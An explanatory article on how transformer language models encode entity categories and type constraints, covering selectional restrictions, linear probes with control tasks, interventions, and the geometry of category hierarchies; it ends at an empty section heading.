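# How transformer language models represent entity categories and type constraints

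## Entity categories, type constraints and how they are looked for inside a model

An entity is anything a text refers to, such as a person, place, object or event. Its entity category is the kind of thing it is. Marie Curie and "the teacher" are people, Lagos is a city, and a laptop is an artefact. Many positions in a sentence accept only certain categories, and this requirement is called a type constraint. In a sentence with "bought", for example, the buyer must be a person or something that acts like one, such as a company. Computer programs also have type constraints. A square-root function accepts a number but rejects a word. When a word places the constraint on the phrases around it, as a verb does on its subject and object, linguists call it a selectional restriction. "The laptop bought the teacher" breaks the restriction on "bought" and so contains a type violation, because a laptop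 is the wrong kind of thing to be the buyer.

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems, learn by predicting the next piece of text. Ordinary training text does not label teachers as persons or laptops as artefacts. The models still write about teachers who buy laptops and seldom about laptops that buy teachers, so they must have learned the distinction or something that usually goes along with it. Most of the difficulty is in determining which of the two they have learned.

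### Where the idea comes from

Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, gave the idea its modern form and called it a "selection restriction". They wanted to know what speakers understand about a sentence beyond its grammar. "The paint is silent" has the same grammatical structure as "The street is wide", but speakers immediately notice that it is odd. Katz and Fodor explained this with a dictionary that breaks each sense of a word into semantic markers, such as (Human), (Male) or (Physical Object), plus whatever is specific to that sense. A sense can also restrict which words it combines with. "Spinster", used as an adjective, requires a noun with the marker (Human). "Insecticide" lacks that marker, so the rules give "spinster insecticide" no reading.

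Type constraints also help select among the senses of ambiguous words. Katz and Fodor list two senses of "colorful" (bright in colour, vivid in character) and three of "ball" (a dance, a round object, a cannon shot), which makes six combinations. The "vivid in character" sense applies only to aesthetic objects and social activities, so it cannot combine with the round object or the cannon shot, and four combinations remain. A phrase is a type violation when the constraints rule out every combination.

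Two years later, Chomsky moved the restrictions into the grammar in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*. Nouns carry features such as [+Animate] or [+Abstract], and a verb such as "frighten" carries a feature that allows an abstract subject and an animate object. This yields a scale of deviance. "Sincerity may virtue the boy" has a noun where a verb belongs. "Sincerity may elapse the boy" gives an object to a verb that takes none. "Sincerity may admire the boy" is the least deviant because it breaks only a selectional rule. Chomsky also noticed that readers can often interpret such sentences as metaphors ("misery loves company"), and that a sentence can contain a violation and still be acceptable, as in "it is nonsense to speak of frightening sincerity". He left open whether the restrictions belong to syntax or to meaning.

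Philosophers call these sentences category mistakes, Gilbert Ryle's term, and still disagree about what is wrong with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes four views of a sentence like "The number two is blue". It may be ungrammatical, grammatical but meaningless (historically the most popular view), meaningful but neither true nor false, or false and odd for some other reason. One objection to the first view is that Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes and no other fruit, so the grammar would need a feature for being a grape. An objection to the second is that "The thing I am thinking about is green" is fine when the thing is a pen and odd when it is the number two, yet whether a sentence is meaningful does not change from one occasion to the next.

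For work on language models, the grape example matters more than the conclusion. If restrictions can be that narrow, a short list of categories can't account for them, and there is no sharp line between a restriction and ordinary knowledge of which words go together.

*Selectional Restrictions in HPSG* (Androutsopoulos and Dale, 2000) added selectional restrictions to a formal theory of grammar, with practical systems such as database interfaces in mind. The method uses a hierarchy of sorts, in which bananas fall under edible things and technicians under persons. In "Tom ate a keyboard", "ate" contributes the constraint that its object is edible, and "keyboard" the constraint that the object is a keyboard. The program searches for a sort that satisfies both and, finding none, counts the sentence as a violation, whereas it does find one for "Tom ate a banana". Androutsopoulos and Dale acknowledged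 that the method has limits. The keyboard sentence is acceptable if Tom is a circus performer who gnaws on computer parts, and "Tom cannot eat a keyboard" is acceptable even without that context.

### Unlikely, impossible, false, or of the wrong kind

A sentence can go wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) pairs each of 70 phrase openings with a set of endings that differ in how possible they make the event. The first four rows below come from that paper, and the last adds an ordinary factual error.

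| Example | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| chilling a drink using ice | probable | the usual way |
| chilling a drink using snow | improbable | unconventional, but it would work |
| chilling a drink using fire | impossible | physics forbids it |
| chilling a drink using yesterday | type violation | a time stands where a physical thing belongs |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | false | a city stands where a city belongs, but it is the wrong one |

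Fire can't do the job, but it is a physical thing, and a fairy tale could have a flame that cools. Yesterday is not a physical thing, and it couldn't cool anything even in a story. Hu and colleagues call this condition "inconceivable" and regard it as the one closest to a violated selectional restriction. In the Sydney sentence, by contrast, every word is of the right kind but the claim is false.

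The line between impossible events and type violations is not always clear. Hu and colleagues classed "washing your hair with a rainbow" as impossible, but granted that it might instead violate a restriction of "wash" to liquids. Their type violations also all put something abstract or non-physical where something concrete belongs, which is about as wide as a mismatch can be. A laptop that buys a teacher is a narrower mismatch, and a result for "yesterday" may not apply to it.

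Surprisal is the easiest thing to measure in a model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word or sentence, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. High surprisal alone does not identify a type violation, because "fire", "yesterday" and a rare but sensible word are all unlikely after "chilling a drink using". A cleaner comparison uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property under test. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so rare vocabulary cannot explain a difference in surprisal, although the position of each noun also changes.

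### Hidden states and linear probes

Surprisal comes from the model's output, so researchers also study the computation that produces that output. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn, and at each layer a token's vector can take in information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026) examines the small Google model Gemma 3 4B at 35 layers, where each hidden state has 2,560 numbers. Hidden states have to carry more than the category of the current word. If a text introduces Kim as a plumber and Lee as a nurse, the model also needs to keep track of who has which job. Researchers call this link between an entity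 and its attributes binding.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no label, such as person or not, it has the form

p(y=1|h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights the same length as h, b is a single number, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples.

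Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 2,560, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If the state for "teacher" is (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the probe gives "teacher" an 88% chance of being a person. For "laptop", at (0.2, 1.4), the sum is 0.4 − 1.4 − 0.5 = −1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.18. A state at (0.9, 1.3), say for "robot", has a sum of exactly 0 and so a probability of 0.5. All the states with a sum of 0 lie on a straight line, and w is perpendicular to that line, pointing towards the side the probe classifies as persons.

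A probe's performance is often reported as an AUC (or AUROC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The difference vector is another way to find a direction, without a classifier. It is the average difference between the hidden states of paired sentences that differ in one property. With "teacher" and "laptop" as the only pair, it is (1.3, −0.9), which points almost the same way as w.

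### Why a good probe score can mislead

If a probe separates persons from artefacts with 97% accuracy, the model may represent the category, or the probe itself may have learned the task from the labels, using the hidden states only to identify each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure the second possibility. They used ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag every time the word occurred. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

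A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly more accurate tagging than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective, at 31.4 points, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

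The 71.2% is the worrying figure for entity categories because it shows that even a linear probe can recognise many words from their hidden states and attach an arbitrary label to each. "Teacher" refers to a person in nearly every sentence, so a probe that has only memorised a list of nouns will appear to have found a category. The direct remedy is to test the probe on held-out words. If it is trained on "nurse" and "laptop" and tested on "plumber" and "stapler", memorised labels won't help. Frequency may still help the probe if the persons in the test set are more common words than the artefacts, and spelling may help too, so the two groups should match on both.

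A lexical baseline is a classifier that uses only the words in the text, so it measures how well the label can be predicted without the language model. Jackson and colleagues, who probed for the nationality of an imagined academic author, trained one on weighted counts of words and word pairs and compared it with their probe. They also trained probes on one family of prompts and tested them on another. Their remaining control randomly shuffled the nationality labels across whole texts. This is a milder test than Hewitt and Liang's because it leaves no stable link between a word and a label for the probe to memorise, and it mainly measures chance performance.

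Control tasks have critics. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected that a word in a control task always gets the same label. Real "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb; control-task "love" is only ever one of them, so the task rewards pure memorising and barely resembles language. The objection points towards a better test for categories as well. Androutsopoulos and Dale contrast "Tom repaired the printer" with "The printer called this morning". The word is the same and the category is not, so a list of nouns cannot settle it. (In the second sentence the evidence arrives only with "called", so in a left-to-right model the probe has to read that token or a later one.)

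In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that used a prompt in place of a classifier scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the set, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Even when a control task's labels are random, the hidden states may contain information that helps predict them.

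A control also has to match the shortcut available to the probe, which may not be the word's identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state into another run of the model would succeed. Success varied with the position the state came from, so one control assigned random labels to positions. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and the probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe for type violations could similarly rely on grammatical position if the noun that violates the constraint always came first.

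Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, went further, using a transformer trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, where they knew the truth exactly. They compared how well a probe could recover the robot's situation under the real meanings of the commands and under altered ones. If the altered meanings are no harder for the probe to learn, any advantage for the real meanings must come from the model. The method is hard to apply to natural language because it requires an alternative world, such as one where dogs are artefacts, and it is hard to imagine what English text would look like in that world.

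### From reading out to intervening

Passing every control shows that a category is decodable, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this gap to the set-up, because the model and the probe are trained separately on different tasks and the probe's success does not affect what the model does. Belinkov cites work with Ravichander and Hovy in which probes could predict a property from the hidden states even though it never varied in the training data and so could not help with the task.

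To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the model's internal activity and observe the output. One such intervention, ablation, removes part of that activity, such as the part of each hidden state that lies along w. In the two-dimensional example, this moves "teacher" from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0) and "laptop" from (0.2, 1.4) to (0.6, 1.2). Both now give w·h = 0, so the probe cannot tell them apart. Researchers then check whether the model's predictions after "The laptop" also change. If they do not, the model was not relying on that direction, or it had the same information somewhere else.

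Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes detect, so each property needs its own test. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and deleted the information each probe found. Removing a property that probes detected easily did not always do much damage to the model's predictions. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to shift hidden states towards the correct grammatical number, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects.

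Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on "The teacher bought" and stores the state at "teacher", then runs it on "The laptop bought" and replaces the state at "laptop" with the stored one. If the continuation then resembles that of the first sentence, the state at that position influences the output. A single patch does not isolate personhood, however, because the stored state also carries everything else it encodes about teachers. Steering is more targeted because it adds a chosen vector to the hidden state, often a difference vector multiplied by some strength. If the strength is too high, the hidden state takes a value the model never produces on its own, and a change in output is then poor evidence of how the model normally works.

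Even a successful intervention does not show whether the model's category is the one linguists have named. A probe needs labels, as Belinkov points out, and researchers have to choose them beforehand. If a model groups companies and robots with people because they all perform actions, a probe for "person" can still score well, and steering along its direction can still change the output.

Sparse autoencoders do not require labels to be chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the method reached billion-parameter scale in mid-2024. They list known problems including duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change with the random seed of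 the training run. A person or another model labels each feature after training by looking at the words that activate it, and a label such as "occupations" may fit most of those words but not all.

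## Reading an entity's category from hidden states

Categories such as person, place and organisation are among the easiest properties for a probe to recover. Explaining why a probe succeeds is harder, because an entity's category is often explicit in the text around its name and sometimes evident from the name itself.

### Early comparisons

In *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, Runge and Hovy (2020) compared eight ways to represent an entity as a single vector. Their 22 probing tasks covered the entity's category, its relations to other entities, facts about it, the words used near it and how often Wikipedia pages link to it. The categories came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia that sorts entities at several levels of detail. At each level, they trained a linear probe (logistic regression) on 500 entities per category. The scores below are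 F1, which combines precision (the share of entities assigned to a category that belong to it) with recall (the share of entities in a category that the probe finds).

| Source of the entity's vector | 20 broad categories | 33 narrower ones | 60 narrower still |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, reading the Wikipedia page | 97.9 | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| Average of fixed word vectors from the same page | 93.6 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
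| BigGraph, trained on a graph of DBpedia facts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| A recurrent network trained to link names to entities | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Random guessing would score about 5, 3 and 2. BERT, an early transformer from Google, scores very well, but its vector is an average over the first 512 words of the entity's Wikipedia page, which usually state the category, often in an opening sentence of the form "X is a Y". Averaging fixed word vectors, with no transformer, already scores 93.6. BERT improves on this method by about 4 points on the broad categories and 10 on the narrowest. BigGraph's training data included the category labels themselves.

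Runge and Hovy also noticed that a probe can use an entity's category to predict other facts about it. Their probe used BERT-large vectors to predict which of two random places had the larger area, and was right 76.1% of the time. When they paired places of the same category, the score fell to 70.8%, because the probe could no longer rely on countries being larger than villages. Probes for relations have the same weakness. They can often predict the relation "diocese" because one of the two entities is a bishop. Even so, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes relations as harder to classify from internal states than named entities.

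Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, studied much more abstract categories. A foundational ontology is a list of the most general kinds of thing, meant to apply in any subject. They used six classes from the DOLCE ontology: persons, cognitive events, geographical objects, biological objects, information objects and functional objects such as cars. Each of their 2,760 examples was a word in a sentence. "Ventricle" in a sentence about a heart is a biological object. "Appendix" in "as noted in the Appendix" is an information object, though it would not be one in a medical text.

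In the main task, the probe received an average of the hidden states for the word and its sentence. With RoBERTa-large, a BERT-style model from Facebook, a linear probe reached 40% accuracy and a small neural network 57%, where guessing gives 17%. The figures show a substantial advantage for non-linear probes only on this task, although Jullien and colleagues concluded that there was one on all three of their tasks. When the probe had to judge whether a proposed class was right, the best scores were 66% for a non-linear probe and 63% for a linear one. When the probes read only the target word's hidden states, the linear probe was more accurate in 5 of the 12 models.

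Averaging probably explains much of the gap between the linear and non-linear probes. A sentence average mixes the target word's category with those of all its neighbours, and a non-linear probe can separate them in more ways. The gap therefore shows that the average contained information that the linear probe's single weighted sum did not extract, but not that the model stores a word's category in a non-linear form.

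There are two other possible explanations for the neural network probe's lead over the linear probe. The neural network probe may have worked out the category from the identities of the words, which is the danger Hewitt and Liang described. In RoBERTa-large it scored about 27% on randomly assigned labels and the linear probe about 20%, so it was fitting somewhat more noise, but not enough to explain a 17-point lead. The training set was also small, with 552 examples for states of 768 numbers or more, and a linear probe might have done better with more data. A category that only a non-linear probe can read may still be useful to the model, whose later layers are also non-linear, but it would be hard to remove by ablating one direction.

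### Building a name recogniser out of probes

Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and labelling each with a category. Developers usually train a separate model for it. In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, Popovič and Färber (2024) built a recogniser called EMBER by attaching two probes to a frozen decoder model, which generates text from left to right. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used two standard datasets. CoNLL-2003 is news text with four categories (person, organisation, location and miscellaneous), and OntoNotes 5 has 18 categories, including events and works of art.

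Take the phrase "New York Film Festival". EMBER processes it in three steps.

1. The first probe reads the hidden state of each token at a single layer (layer 36 for CoNLL, layer 30 for OntoNotes) and outputs a category or "not a name". At "York" the best answer is a place. At "Festival" it is an event.
2. The second probe finds where names begin and end, and it reads attention weights instead of hidden states. An attention weight measures how much one token draws on an earlier one. GPT-2 XL has 25 attention heads in each of its 48 layers, which gives 1,200 weights for any pair of tokens. When the token after "Festival" arrives, the probe takes its 1,200 weights back to "New" and estimates whether a name started there and has just ended. Waiting one token helps, since "New York" may or may not be a complete name until the next word appears.
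3. EMBER copies the category predicted at the last token, here "event", back over the whole name.

The third step raised F1 on the CoNLL validation set from 71.1, with a separate label for each token, to 90.5 with the combined method. On OntoNotes, F1 rose from 64.4 to 79.4. The final test scores were 85.1 on CoNLL and 79.3 on OntoNotes, well below the 94.6 and 91.9 of the best systems trained specifically for the task.

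Most of EMBER's errors come from finding names rather than categorising them. When Popovič and Färber supplied the correct boundaries, a probe could predict the category from the hidden state of the name's last token with an F1 of 95.5 on CoNLL and 92.7 on OntoNotes. Because they wanted a working tool, they used probes with 4,096 hidden units, which is more than enough to memorise labels for individual words. The scores also pool names that occur in the training data with names that do not. These scores are good evidence that the hidden state contains enough information to predict the category, but much weaker evidence that the model has already computed it.

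EMBER can also run while the model generates text. Popovič and Färber had GPT-2 XL continue 50 news texts by 100 tokens each and labelled the names by hand. F1 was 80.9 on the original texts and 74.1 on the continuations. The category probe did about equally well on both (87.9 and 88.2, given the correct boundaries), but the boundary probe missed many more names in the continuations, apparently because attention weights differ when the model processes its own output. Retraining the boundary probe on generated text nearly closed the gap, with F1 at 78.8 on the originals and 78.1 on the continuations. The test was small, with 91 names in the originals and 297 in the continuations. Running EMBER slowed generation by about 1%, compared with 44% for running a separate recogniser after every token.

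In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small probe to find mentions of entities without categorising them. It found 93% of the labelled mentions across 13 datasets. In Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, it worked almost as well after the first of 16 layers as after any later one. Categories seem to become readable later. In GPT-2 XL, Popovič and Färber got worse results from early layers than from layers about two thirds of the way up. This is a loose comparison because the models and probes differ, but it makes sense, since a capital letter is often enough to mark something as a name but gives little information about what the name refers to.

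All these scores depend on what a trained probe has learned. In *NER Retriever*, Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) first measured categories without training a probe. They took 20 sentences for each of 20 fine-grained categories, such as drug and disease, and checked whether two mentions of the same category had more similar vectors than two mentions of different categories. Of 416 kinds of internal vector in Llama 3.1 8B, the value vectors in block 17 of 32, which attention passes from one token to later ones, did best, with an AUC of 0.78. The best vectors in Mistral 7B reached only 0.60, and those in Gemma 2 only 0.56.

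Cosine similarity uses every dimension of the vector, so differences in topic or spelling can mask a category that takes up only a few dimensions. The 0.56 it gives for Gemma 2 therefore doesn't show that the model hardly represents categories. A trained probe can ignore the irrelevant dimensions, which makes its 0.78 more informative, although picking the best of 416 candidates inflates that figure a little.

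### Names of several tokens

EMBER reads an entity's category from the hidden state at the last token of its name because, in a left-to-right model, that is the first state that can depend on the whole name.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name ends up in that last state. They took the state from one run of a model and inserted it into a new run in place of an input word, followed by a learned vector that instructs the model to write out the name. They kept the model frozen and used the same learned vector for every name, which leaves the vector little room to memorise names. They call the method the Entity Lens when they use it to inspect the tokens of a running text.

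The names came from CoNLL-2003 and had a median length of three tokens. From the last token alone, the best models reproduced up to about 65% of names exactly, and the middle layers gave the best results. A control experiment in Microsoft's Phi-2 used random three-token sequences from the same texts, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them. The last token of a name therefore holds far more information about the tokens before it than the last token of an arbitrary phrase does.

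Still, about a third of names were not reconstructed from the hidden state at their last token. A name's frequency in the training data affected reconstruction more than its number of tokens. A common name behaves almost like a single word, while "Mandelbrot", split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", is hard to reconstruct from the state at "t". Phi-2 reproduced 93% of names when it could also copy from the original text in its input. For a rare name, then, a model can leave the details at the earlier tokens and retrieve them through attention later.

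At Phi-2's input layer, averaging the states of all the tokens in a name, instead of using only the last one, raised the share of names reconstructed exactly from 33% to 51%. But averaging made it harder to recover a landmark's country. The same researchers trained a linear map from a landmark's state to its country's state, using 50 landmarks whose country the model could already recall. The map gave the right country for 74% of the test landmarks with last-token states, and scored lower with averaged ones. The average seems to keep more of a name's spelling, and the last token more of what the model has learned about the entity. The researchers did not test category labels, but a category is more like a country than a spelling, so the result favours EMBER's use of the last token.

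In one example, the input was "The City of Lights iconic landmark". With the Entity Lens, Phi-2 produced "Paris" at "Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark", although the text names neither.

### Name, knowledge or context

A probe that correctly labels Lagos as a place may be relying on the form of the name, as it could with "Nashville" or "Acme Inc.". It may instead be relying on what the model learned about Lagos in training, or on surrounding text such as "flew to" just before the name. A high score on ordinary text doesn't show which one the probe is using, because the three nearly always agree.

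In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) separated the form of a name from its context, although they studied identity rather than category. They tested whether mentions of the same entity form a cluster apart from mentions of other entities. For each entity, they drew a cluster around the average of its mentions, then measured how many of the mentions inside belonged to that entity and how many of the entity's mentions were inside. Ambiguous names are important here because a method that uses only the form of a name must give the same vector to Georgia the country and Georgia the US state.

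In Llama 2 7B, the overall score for ambiguous names, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.38 at the input, where each token's vector depends only on the token, to 0.87 at layer 8. The two Georgias were mixed together at the input but clearly separated by layer 8. Since the name is identical, the difference must come from the context. For entities with several names, the overall score rose from 0.30 to 0.81, but it was only 0.5 for a basketball team called both Saski Baskonia and Taugrés.

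Two features of the method raise its scores. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and read the name's vector on its second appearance, so the vector could also reflect words after the name, which is not possible with EMBER. They also compressed every vector to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the categories. The compression does not fully explain the scores, because fixed word vectors compressed the same way still scored lower.

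They also patched the state for a mention of, say, San Diego into a prompt asking whether the mention referred to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time with states from early layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The model can therefore use the identity in the state, at least when a prompt asks for it. The result doesn't show that the model can use the category, since both answers are cities. States could cluster perfectly by identity without the states for different cities being any closer to each other than to the states for people.

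The evidence that the probe uses stored knowledge is more indirect. Popovič and Färber tested EMBER on WNUT2017, a collection of online posts with many new and unusual names. Even with the correct entity boundaries, EMBER's F1 for categories was 61.1, compared with 95.5 on CoNLL. This gap is consistent with the probe relying on what the model had learned about familiar names. But WNUT2017 also has noisier text and a different set of categories, and either could lower the score.

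Shachar and colleagues provide better evidence that the surrounding text is not the only source. They trained a small network on Llama's value vectors, using 400 categories, and used it to search for sentences that mention entities of other categories, such as "politician". On Wikipedia paragraphs, it did about as well as a keyword search (0.28 against 0.27, where 1 is perfect), because those paragraphs often contain the category words, such as "French singer". On a dataset of short texts with little context, the keyword search scored 0.08 and the network 0.32. The category words were mostly missing there, so the network must have used subtler clues in the context, the form of the name or stored knowledge.

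Separating all three sources requires sentences in which they disagree or in which one is missing. These are examples of what such a test could contain:

| Sentence | Form of the name | Stored knowledge | Text before the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| We talked about Steely Dan | a man's nickname | a band | no clue |
| We talked about Stony Pete | a man's nickname | none, the name is invented | no clue |
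| She flew to Washington | no clue | a president, a city and a state | a place |
| She married Washington | no clue | a president, a city and a state | a person |
| They swam across the Velmora | little | none, the name is invented | a body of water |

If a probe trained on other names labels Steely Dan an organisation and Stony Pete a person, the organisation label must come from stored knowledge. The Washington pair keeps the name and the stored knowledge fixed, so any change in the label comes from the context. The clue has to come before the name. Popovič and Färber illustrate this with GPT-2 XL, where EMBER labels the name in "Harry Potter is a book title" a person but correctly labels it a work of art in "The book is titled Harry Potter". This is a single example, not a measured effect, but comparing the same name in two contexts is the right design.

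Names like Washington and Harry Potter don't test whether the model can infer a category from context alone, because it has already learned both possible categories and the context only has to select one. An invented name has no learned category, so the context has to supply it, as a story does when it introduces a new character. But a probe that labels "Velmora" a body of water may only be detecting that "swam" occurred nearby. A control sentence such as "After they swam across the river, he kissed Velmora" also contains "swam", but here Velmora is a person. If the probe still labels Velmora a body of water, it has picked up the topic of the sentence rather than the category of the entity.

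## How broader and narrower categories are arranged

Some type constraints are broader than others. "Frightened" accepts almost any animate object, such as a judge or a horse, while "drank" requires a liquid, usually a beverage. To satisfy both broad and narrow constraints, a model has to place the same word in several nested categories, such as "dog" in mammals and, more broadly, in animals. Most probes use a flat list of labels, so their scores don't show whether the model also represents this nesting.

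Researchers usually measure how well a model nests categories against WordNet, a database of English word senses that links each noun sense to a more general one by an "is a" relation. The chain that starts at "owl" runs through "bird" and "animal" to "organism". The number of links between two senses measures how far apart they are. WordNet's categories aren't always the ones people would choose. Those under "animal" include "chordate", "aquatic vertebrate" and "young". A sense can also have several parents, so researchers who want a simple tree have to pick one. And in WordNet a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, though people don't judge them that way. So a model whose categories differ from WordNet's isn't necessarily wrong.

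### A narrower category as its parent plus a step at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a model's computation. A language model stores one vector for each token it can output, called the token's unembedding vector. It scores a token by taking the dot product of this vector with the final hidden state, and turns the scores into probabilities:

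P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final hidden state for a text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues whitened the unembedding vectors, which means they shifted and rescaled them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A matching change to the hidden states keeps the model's predictions the same. The whitened vector for y is g(y).

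They then defined what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding ℓ_animal to the hidden state should make the next word more likely to be an animal, without affecting anything else. In particular, it shouldn't change the odds between a mammal and a bird, or it would be partly a vector for "mammal". Adding ℓ_animal changes the log-odds between two words y₁ and y₀ by ℓ_animal·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), so every animal word must have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of 0. Park and colleagues proved that if such vectors exist, the parent's vector is orthogonal (at right angles) to the step from parent to child:

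ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

For a two-dimensional example, let ℓ_animal be (2, 0) and ℓ_mammal be (2, 2). The step from ℓ_animal to ℓ_mammal is (0, 2), and its dot product with ℓ_animal is 0. The table shows how three words' scores change when each vector is added to the hidden state.

| Vector added | dog, at (2, 2) | eagle, at (2, −2) | rock, at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_animal = (2, 0) | +4 | +4 | 0 |
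| the step from animal to mammal = (0, 2) | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| ℓ_mammal = (2, 2) | +8 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector raises the probabilities of "dog" and "eagle" by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same. The step from the animal vector to the mammal vector favours mammals over other animals. The mammal vector is the sum of the animal vector and this step, and adding it raises the probability of "dog" but not "eagle".

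A set of alternatives forms a polytope, a shape with one corner for each alternative. Mammal, bird and fish, for example, form a triangle. In theory, every mammal word projects exactly onto the mammal corner, but in Google's Gemma 2B, the words scatter around the corners.

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet categories, using 70% of each category's words and testing on the rest. In Gemma 2B, the held-out words had projections close to the predicted value of 1, and random words had projections close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words' projections fell to about 0. The category vectors therefore generalise beyond the words used to estimate them.

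They also calculated how adding a vector would change the output. Adding the vector from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds between one particular mammal and one particular reptile could easily change by a factor of three. The calculation uses only the category vectors and the unembedding vectors, so it gives the same answer for every text and doesn't show whether the model's layers ever make such a shift.

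### Right angles between meaningless categories

Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In Gemma 2B, with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this near-orthogonality, together with whitening, accounts for Park and colleagues' results. They found the same right angles and polytopes for categories filled with random words, and even in an untrained model.

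Their toy example has six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are all at right angles. Suppose a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant", a kind of blegg. If a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The made-up categories pass the test perfectly. (Golechha and colleagues add the members' vectors instead of averaging them, which gives the parent the right direction but the wrong length for the equation to hold.)

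Park replied with controls from a revised version of the paper. If the parent is a random category, the cosine is far from 0. This is expected because the step is the child's vector minus the parent's, and for two unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the step is about −0.71. A value near 0 therefore requires the child's vector to contain the parent's. But shuffled unembedding vectors also gave values near 0, because every word in the child category was also in the parent category, and this overlap is enough to produce a right angle, as with the bleggs.

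The more informative control removed the guaranteed overlap by drawing a separate 70% of the words for each category. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. So the real vectors for different mammals share something that those for random groups of words don't. The polytopes are weaker evidence, since any three vectors that aren't in a line form a triangle.

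The right angles also depend on whitening, as Park and colleagues' cosines were no longer near 0 without it. Their whitening method works only for the final layer, so studying the geometry of earlier layers requires a different approach.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

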